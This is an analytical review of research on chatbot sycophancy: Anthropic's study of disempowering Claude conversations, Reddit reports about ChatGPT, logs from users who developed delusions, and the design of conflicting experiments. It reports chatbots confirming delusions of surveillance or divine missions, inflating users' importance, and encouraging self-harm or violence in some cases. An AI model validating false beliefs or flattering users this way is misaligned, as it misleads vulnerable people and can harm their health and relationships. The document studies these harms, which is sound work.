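In an Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer website, all from one week in December 2025. They looked for situational disempowerment, their term for a person having false beliefs about reality, making value judgments that are not truly their own or acting against their own values. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones for the researchers.

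A transcript seldom shows a user's values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user as none, mild, moderate or severe. They looked separately for signs of an actual effect, such as a user writing that she had sent a message drafted by Claude and regretted it.

| | Beliefs about reality | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
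| Example of severe potential | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented facts | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | The user leaves many decisions to Claude |
| Conversations with severe potential | 0.076% | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.01% to 0.076% |
| Conversations with signs of an actual effect | 0.048% | None found | 0.018% |
| Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Above average | Above average | Above average |
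| Thumbs-up rate with signs of an actual effect | Above average | Well below average | Well below average |

The ratings in the last two rows come from a separate set of over 500,000 conversations, so they include effects on value judgments that the main sample did not.

The column on beliefs is the most relevant to sycophancy. Claude distorted beliefs mostly by validating what users already thought, and rarely by making things up. In some severe cases, it assured people over dozens of exchanges that they were under surveillance or had a divine mission, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Most conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs escalated as users built on each confirmation. The ratings for value judgments and actions depend more on how much the user handed over to Claude. A user who asks Claude what to do at every turn could count as a severe case even if Claude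 often tells them they are wrong.

Severe cases were rare overall, but the rate varied by topic. Software development made up about 40% of conversations and seldom raised any concern, which lowers the overall rate. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind.

The figures also count conversations, not people. Severe distortion of beliefs almost certainly does not occur at random, because a person who believes he is being followed may bring this up every day. If it did, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have about a one in three chance of experiencing it at least once. The researchers looked at each conversation in isolation, so their data cannot show whether many users had one such conversation or a few had many.

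Small errors in the ratings could also matter. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but one level can be the difference between moderate and severe. The model rated about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations as severe distortion of beliefs. If it had wrongly given that rating to 1 in 2,000 conversations, about 750 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

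### How users rated those conversations

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and this pattern was the same across topics. This does not prove that they liked the disempowering part. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply, and users who rate conversations may differ from those who do not.

The researchers compared the ratings of conversations that showed signs of an actual effect on the user with the average rating. They did not ask anyone to rate a conversation again after acting on it. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more approval than average. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most expressed no regret. This fits the experiments in which people considered an assistant fair when it agreed with them.

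Approval ratings were much lower when people had acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a message written by Claude to a romantic interest or relative, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases, which partly explains the low ratings. People who were pleased with the result, or who regretted sending the message but never came back, would be harder to detect.

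The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and signs of user vulnerability also increased. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. People may also have had less reason to rate other conversations as models made fewer basic mistakes. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the trend to any one cause.

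### What ChatGPT users wrote on Reddit

Chat transcripts seldom show what users later thought of an assistant's behaviour. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025, found by searching the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT for 73 terms related to sycophancy. The researchers estimate that users voiced serious concern about sycophancy in 9.5% of the discussions and expressed positive feelings about it or related behaviour in 10%. About 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions for reducing sycophancy, and 1.4% mentioned addiction.

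These estimates come from counting words on prepared lists, including one of emotional words. A comment like "I'd be happy if it stopped flattering me" contains a positive word but is a complaint, so the method is too crude to show whether praise or concern was more common.

The posts are more useful for the experiences they describe. One person with health anxiety wrote that ChatGPT gave them illness statistics without question, which kept the anxiety going. Another described people who drifted away from friends because ChatGPT always told them their friends were the problem. Others wrote that its validation had helped them recognise abuse, manage a mental health crisis or calm an autistic meltdown, and some credited it with saving their lives.

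Some of the praise was specifically for GPT-4o. A commenter who claimed to work in mental health valued it for telling people that seeking help had taken courage, not only calling them wonderful. If that was true of the person, the reply was not sycophantic. Some of the positive discussions may therefore be about emotional support rather than flattery, and a company that removed both could take away something that helped people.

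Users' memories of particular models may also be unreliable. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that it withdrew an overly agreeable version in April.

### Chat logs from people with delusions

The most serious reports concern people who developed delusions during long conversations with a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people harmed in this way, one of whom died by suicide. The users or their families provided the logs, which contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Around half of the logs involved pseudoscientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and a similar number involved a belief that the AI was sentient.

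The researchers drew up 28 labels for what users and chatbots wrote, and had an AI model apply them. Its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78% of the time on a test sample. It flagged signs of sycophancy in most of the chatbots' messages (the paper gives both "more than 70%" and "more than 80%"). That total includes messages that summarised what the user had just said, which a good listener might also do. More tellingly, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One suggested that an idea could become intellectual property worth billions.

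Logs are direct evidence of what a chatbot wrote, and some of the replies were dangerous regardless of the user's other circumstances. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. It also encouraged some users who expressed violent thoughts, but the paper gives the rate as 33% in one place and 17% in another.

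GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats. It was ChatGPT's default for a long time, and the researchers could not identify which model nine participants used, so this figure does not show that GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models. The update that OpenAI withdrew was in use for less than a week, so it cannot explain most of these cases.

### One case and three difficulties

The case of Eugene Torres, an accountant, shows why such reports are hard to interpret. According to press reports cited by Konigsberg, Torres had no history of mental illness when he began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice, but survived.

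We know about Torres because something went badly wrong and a newspaper reported it. Someone who mentioned a similar idea to a chatbot and dropped it the next day would not make the news. Moore and colleagues' sample has the same selection problem. They recruited people who reported harm, many through a support group called the Human Line Project, and excluded logs without signs of delusion. Sycophancy might be just as common in the logs of people who came to no harm.

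The Human Line Project, a support group, has recorded nearly 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbot use, and press reports link at least 14 deaths to such episodes. These reports cannot show whether chatbots cause additional delusions, because researchers would also need to know how many similar people develop them without a chatbot. If, for example, 1 adult in 10,000 develops a delusion each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, that would be 50,000 people a year among 500 million users, and many of them would presumably tell their chatbot about it. The reports cannot show that the problem is rare either, because most people who suffer a delusion never report it to a support group. To find out what distinguishes the affected users, researchers would need a comparison group of people who used chatbots as heavily but did not develop delusions.

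Cause and effect may also run the other way. If Torres had begun to doubt reality for some other reason, he might have spent more time with the chatbot and asked it more leading questions, so its agreement would be partly a result of his delusion. Ketamine could have contributed too, since it can make the world seem unreal. The timing counts somewhat against both explanations, because he reportedly first used the chatbot for ordinary office work and took more ketamine on its advice. But the early signs of a delusion are easy to miss, and someone looking back may date its start to the conversations they remember best.

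The same difficulty affects one of the main findings from the logs. After a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Moore and colleagues conclude at one point that such themes "promoted extremely long conversations", but acknowledge elsewhere that the themes could also result from heavy use. People who are already in a long conversation with a chatbot may be more likely to express romantic interest. Users also led some of these exchanges. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to do so within the next three messages.

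Influence can run in both directions at once, as in the models of spiralling belief and in Mehta and colleagues' analysis of chat logs, so a chatbot could make a delusion worse without having started it.

Medical records avoid some of the selection bias, because doctors write them for other purposes. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes in which Olsen and colleagues found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. These patients were already in psychiatric care, so the review cannot show how often chatbots harm people who were previously well.

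### The attorneys general's letter

Public officials have acted on the reported cases without waiting for better evidence. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to the main chatbot companies, demanding that they reduce the harm from "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Apple and Replika among the recipients.

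According to Inside Investigator, they asked for safety tests, warnings to users, outside audits and policies for recalling harmful models. Storyboard18 (2025) reported that they also wanted companies to directly notify users exposed to potentially harmful outputs, as companies do after a data breach.

The letter is evidence of official concern, but it does not separately measure harm. The officials justify it by citing chatbot interactions that they say led to mental health struggles, self-harm and violence (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). The difficulties with Torres's case also apply here. A company can still have good reason to stop a chatbot from confirming delusions before anyone knows how many the chatbot has caused, much as a doctor would not confirm a patient's delusion.

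Warnings have the least experimental support of the measures requested, since Ibrahim and colleagues' labels had no clear effect on how people judged their quarrels. Outside audits could do more to settle whether assistants cause harm if auditors could compare the conversations of people who came to harm with those of similar users who did not. Moore and colleagues make a related proposal, that companies share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers.

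## Why the studies disagree and what their designs can show

We have to rely on experiments to learn how sycophancy affects people, because records of public use cannot show this, and the experiments seem to disagree. A single conversation with a sycophantic assistant made people more confident that they had been right in a quarrel, but in the paid tasks a mildly sycophantic assistant drew people away from their initial leanings. Much of the disagreement may come from how the researchers set up their experiments.

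| Experiment | Participants | Model | Comparison | Length | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined quarrels | 1,605 | GPT-4o | Critical reply | One reply | Judgments, intentions | Published in *Science* |
| Cheng and colleagues, real quarrels | 800 | GPT-4o | Critical assistant | One chat of 8 turns | Judgments, intentions | Published in *Science* |
| Rathje and colleagues, politics | 3,285 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | Default, challenging, chat about pets | One short chat | Opinions, certainty | Preprint |
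| Batista and Griffiths, number puzzle | 557 | GPT-5.1 | Disconfirming agent, random examples | A few rounds | Right answers, confidence | Preprint |
| Bo and colleagues, faulty programs | 24 | GPT-4.1 | Low-sycophancy chatbot | 10 to 15 minutes with each | Quality of repairs | Conference paper (CHI 2026) |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, thirty tasks | 1,510 | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | Default, no chat | Up to 4 minutes a task | Choices, mostly paid | Working paper |
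| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week trial | 1,364 | GPT-4o | Neutral, challenging, no AI | 12 chats | Survey answers | Working paper |
| Naveed and Fain, policies and emails | 398 | GPT-5.4-mini | Objective, default | Two or three short tasks | Opinions, ratings, graded emails | Submitted manuscript |

The two results that conflict most come from studies with no comparison group in common. Cheng and colleagues compared their sycophantic assistant only with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann used a default assistant and a group that did not chat.

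### One assistant, three effects

A study's result depends heavily on what it compares the sycophantic assistant with. Suppose people rate how right they were in a quarrel from 1 to 7, and those who have talked to a sycophantic assistant average 4.6.

| Comparison group | Its average | Effect of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging assistant | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Neutral assistant | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| No chat | 4.4 | 0.2 |

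The sycophantic assistant and its users are the same in every row. Most of the largest figure comes from the challenging assistant, which made people doubt themselves:

4.6 − 3.6 = (4.6 − 4.4) + (4.4 − 3.6) = 0.2 + 0.8

Suppose three teams each choose a different one of these comparisons and put 400 people in each group. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the effects are *d* = 0.67, 0.2 and 0.13. The team using the challenging assistant is almost certain to get a statistically significant result. The team using the neutral assistant has about an 80% chance, and the team using no chat has just under a 50% chance. The three teams could easily report a large effect, a small effect and no effect for the same assistant.

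Something similar happened in Naveed and Fain's study. People's opinions moved further from the midpoint of the scale in 19.0% of discussions with the objective assistant, 28.3% with the default one and 26.4% with the strongly sycophantic one. Researchers who compared only the objective and strongly sycophantic assistants might have concluded that sycophancy hardens opinions, but they would have seen no sign of this if they had compared only the default and strongly sycophantic ones. These are descriptive figures from about 50 people per assistant, so chance could explain the differences.

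Conlon and Schwardmann object that the quarrel experiments do not show what effect talking to an AI has compared with deciding without one. Ibrahim and colleagues chose a neutral comparison because affirmation and challenge may each have an effect.

A neutral group would not solve every problem, because it is hard to write a reply that users take as neutral. If users read a neutral reply as quiet approval, as Cheng and colleagues found, the neutral group's average in the example might be 4.5 instead of 4.3, and the measured effect of sycophancy would shrink to 0.1. The best comparison also depends on the decision it is meant to inform. Someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot at all needs the comparison with no chat, while a developer deciding whether to remove validating language needs the neutral one.

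### When the average rises and the gap shrinks

The two teams also measured different things. Cheng and colleagues measured how far, on average, people thought they were in the right, while Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions. The same assistant can raise the average while narrowing the gap.

Suppose half the people in a study think they behaved well and rate themselves 5.5, while the other half feel guilty and rate themselves 3.0. An assistant tells all of them that they did nothing wrong. The confident half's rating rises to 5.8, and the guilty half's rises to 4.0.

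| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confident half | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Guilty half | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Average | 4.25 | 4.9 |
| Gap | 2.5 | 1.8 |

By Cheng and colleagues' measure, the assistant made people feel more in the right. By Conlon and Schwardmann's, it depolarized them.

The studies may disagree because their assistants sided with different things. In the quarrel experiments, the sycophantic assistant approved of what the user had done, even if the user felt bad about it. In the paid tasks, it favoured whichever way the user was leaning. The quarrel experiments took no ratings before the conversation, so they cannot show whether the gap between confident and guilty people grew or shrank.

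### Different kinds of sycophantic assistant

Results from assistants instructed to be sycophantic may not apply to the products people use. This is a greater concern for the more sycophantic assistant that Conlon and Schwardmann used than for the one in the study of real quarrels, which behaved much like commercial assistants.

How much more sycophantic an instruction makes an assistant than ordinary products depends on the behaviour. Naveed and Fain tested how often their assistants' answers matched the user's stated opinion on questions about language-processing research, where 50% would mean the opinion made no difference. The objective assistant matched it 54.8% of the time, the default one 71.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 89.5%. But when users said they really liked a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics, the default assistant was at least as easily swayed as the strongly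 sycophantic one. Its feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that were not ties, against 90.4% for the strongly sycophantic assistant. An experiment about feedback on poems might therefore find no effect of extra sycophancy because the default assistant had little room to become more sycophantic.

Models also change faster than researchers publish. The version of GPT-4o in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues was already more than a year old. Results for default assistants probably go out of date fastest, because they depend on how a company has tuned its product. A comparison between a sycophantic and a neutral assistant depends more on the researchers' instructions, although a newer model may produce better arguments for the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann reduced this problem by testing both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, and the default version of each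 moved people away from their initial leanings.

Most of the sycophantic assistants both approved of the user and gave reasons, so either the approval or the reasons could account for the whole difference in effect between these assistants and neutral ones. Rathje and colleagues varied the two separately, but only for political opinions. Du and colleagues propose separating agreement about facts, judgments and feelings, which they call informational, cognitive and affective sycophancy. The number puzzle involved only facts, the quarrel experiments involved mainly judgments, and the three-week trial also involved a good deal of feeling, so their results could differ without contradicting each other.

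### Paid participants

Most participants were Americans paid to take part online. Conlon and Schwardmann's sample closely matched American adults on gender and race, but 58.7% of the sample had a four-year degree, compared with 33.6% of American adults. People with more education may be better at using the information an assistant gives them, or more confident about ignoring it.

Ibrahim and colleagues caution that effects could differ in size or even direction where customs for seeking support differ. They found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. This slightly eases concern about unusual samples, though such tests have little statistical power.

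Payment can also change how people use a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann promised a bonus to participants whose conversations scored in the top half for being engaged and on topic. This gave people who would skim a reply at home a reason to read it, which may have increased the effect of the assistant's information. Participants could say which tasks they would rather discuss with an AI, but they could not opt out of AI conversations, so the experiment cannot show who would have chosen to consult a chatbot.

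In the three-week trial, people received $10 for completing all 12 conversations, so some probably kept using an assistant they would otherwise have abandoned. Even so, 15.7% of those with an assistant did not complete every conversation, while 10% of the group without AI did not complete both surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in dropout (*p* = 0.36), but their test statistic matches a comparison of only the three assistants, so dropout is a bigger worry for comparisons with the group that had no AI.

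### Answers, actions and time

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants had nothing to lose by saying they intended to apologise or by writing letters that were never sent. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made real choices, which is a considerable advantage, but usually with about $3 at stake at most. Apologising to a sister can be much harder than giving up $3, so neither study shows what people do when they have a lot to lose.

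Participants may also guess what researchers want and answer accordingly. In the label experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues put a warning about sycophancy above the chat, which made the study's subject fairly obvious. Some people may have lowered their trust ratings because that seemed to be the expected answer.

In the paid tasks, participants repeated the same sequence six or seven times: they stated a leaning, talked to an assistant and then chose. Some may have realised that the researchers were looking for changes of mind, which could have exaggerated the difference between chatting and not chatting. This is less likely to explain the difference between the two assistants, because participants did not know that one of them had an extra instruction. The effect also showed no trend across the ten tasks (*p* = 0.91). A trend might have appeared if more participants had realised what the researchers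 were looking for as the tasks went on.

Most of the experiments were also short. A typical conversation in the paid tasks had about nine messages, with around 160 words from the chatbot. The logs that Moore and colleagues collected from people with delusions average about 82 messages per conversation and 250 conversations per person. A reassuring result from such a short exchange is therefore weak evidence about people who use chatbots this heavily. Alarming results after one chat are also uncertain, because the effect may fade by the next day. Even the three-week trial was too short to show whether its effects would grow or level off over months.

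### How much agreement is too much

Researchers need a way to decide how much agreement a situation warrants before they can call agreement sycophantic. The number puzzle has a right answer, but the only standard for the imagined quarrels was a Reddit forum's verdict, and the real quarrels had no verdict. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum may have its own norms and biases. Their results on how often models take the user's side still held up when they used paid online workers' judgments instead.

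Conlon and Schwardmann partly avoided the problem because they counted arguments for and against a user's leaning, which doesn't require a right answer. But a leaning can contain useful information. A person who leans towards giving money to a stranger reveals something about her values that a good adviser would take into account.

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) argues that researchers should ask people whether a reply seems sycophantic. None of the measures it reviewed included this step. When researchers haven't asked, it recommends a plainer term such as "agreeableness bias".

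Rehani and colleagues have since developed a questionnaire for this purpose, but they drew its first items from a limited set of definitions. They are unsure whether everything it measures is sycophancy and whether it leaves anything out. A deeper problem is that people who talked politics with a sycophantic assistant thought it was unbiased, so asking users would miss the sycophancy that works best on them. Users' answers can show how a reply comes across, but someone still has to judge whether its agreement was justified.

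### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would recruit pairs of people in the middle of a minor quarrel and ask each person to write an account of it. Independent readers would see both accounts and decide who, if anyone, should make amends. The researchers would then randomly pick one person from each pair to talk to an assistant. They would know from the readers' decisions which of these people deserved the assistant's support and which did not.

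They would assign those people at random to seven groups:

| Group | Facts and arguments | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Chat about pets | None about the quarrel | None |
| Neutral | Both sides | None |
| Warm but balanced | Both sides | Yes |
| Cool but one-sided | The user's side | None |
| Sycophantic | The user's side | Yes |
| Challenging | The other person's side | None |
| Default | Whatever a current product gives | Whatever a current product gives |

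The pet chat is the control, and comparing the neutral, warm, cool and sycophantic groups separates the effect of facts from the effect of validation. Human raters should check how each assistant comes across, because Yu and Rau found that AI models ranked replies correctly by sycophancy but did not use the rating scale quite as people do.

Participants would rate how right they thought they were in the quarrel before the chat, straight after it and four weeks later. With ratings from before and after, researchers could calculate both the average and the gap. Participants could use the assistant as much as they liked during the four weeks, without extra pay. At the end, the other person in the quarrel would report whether they had received an apology. Participants would also use the same assistant for a few of Conlon and Schwardmann's paid tasks that have right answers.

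The results would help to choose between the current explanations:

- If the sycophantic group rates itself well above the challenging group but level with the pet-chat group, criticism probably caused most of the published effect in quarrels.
- If the default assistant moves people towards the readers' verdict and also improves their answers in the paid tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann's result extends to quarrels.
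- If the default assistant improves answers in the paid tasks but makes people whom the readers blamed feel more in the right, its effect depends on the subject, and both teams are right about the situations they studied.

Such an experiment would need about 880 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference in ratings, if the standard deviation is 1.5. If ratings before and after the chat have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier rating multiplies that number by 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, which gives about 450. Seven groups of 450 make 3,150 pairs, so researchers would need to recruit about 3,700 if 15% drop out. Groups of 450 could probably detect a fall in apologies from 50% to 40%, but detecting a fall to 45% would take more than 1,500 pairs in each group.

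The design also raises an ethical problem, because the researchers could not reveal for four weeks that they had assigned the assistant's stance. Meanwhile, someone could damage a friendship by following advice from an assistant instructed to take their side. Researchers could reduce the risk by accepting only minor quarrels and making the sycophantic assistant no more agreeable than products already on sale, but they would then learn little about serious conflicts, where bad advice could do the most harm.
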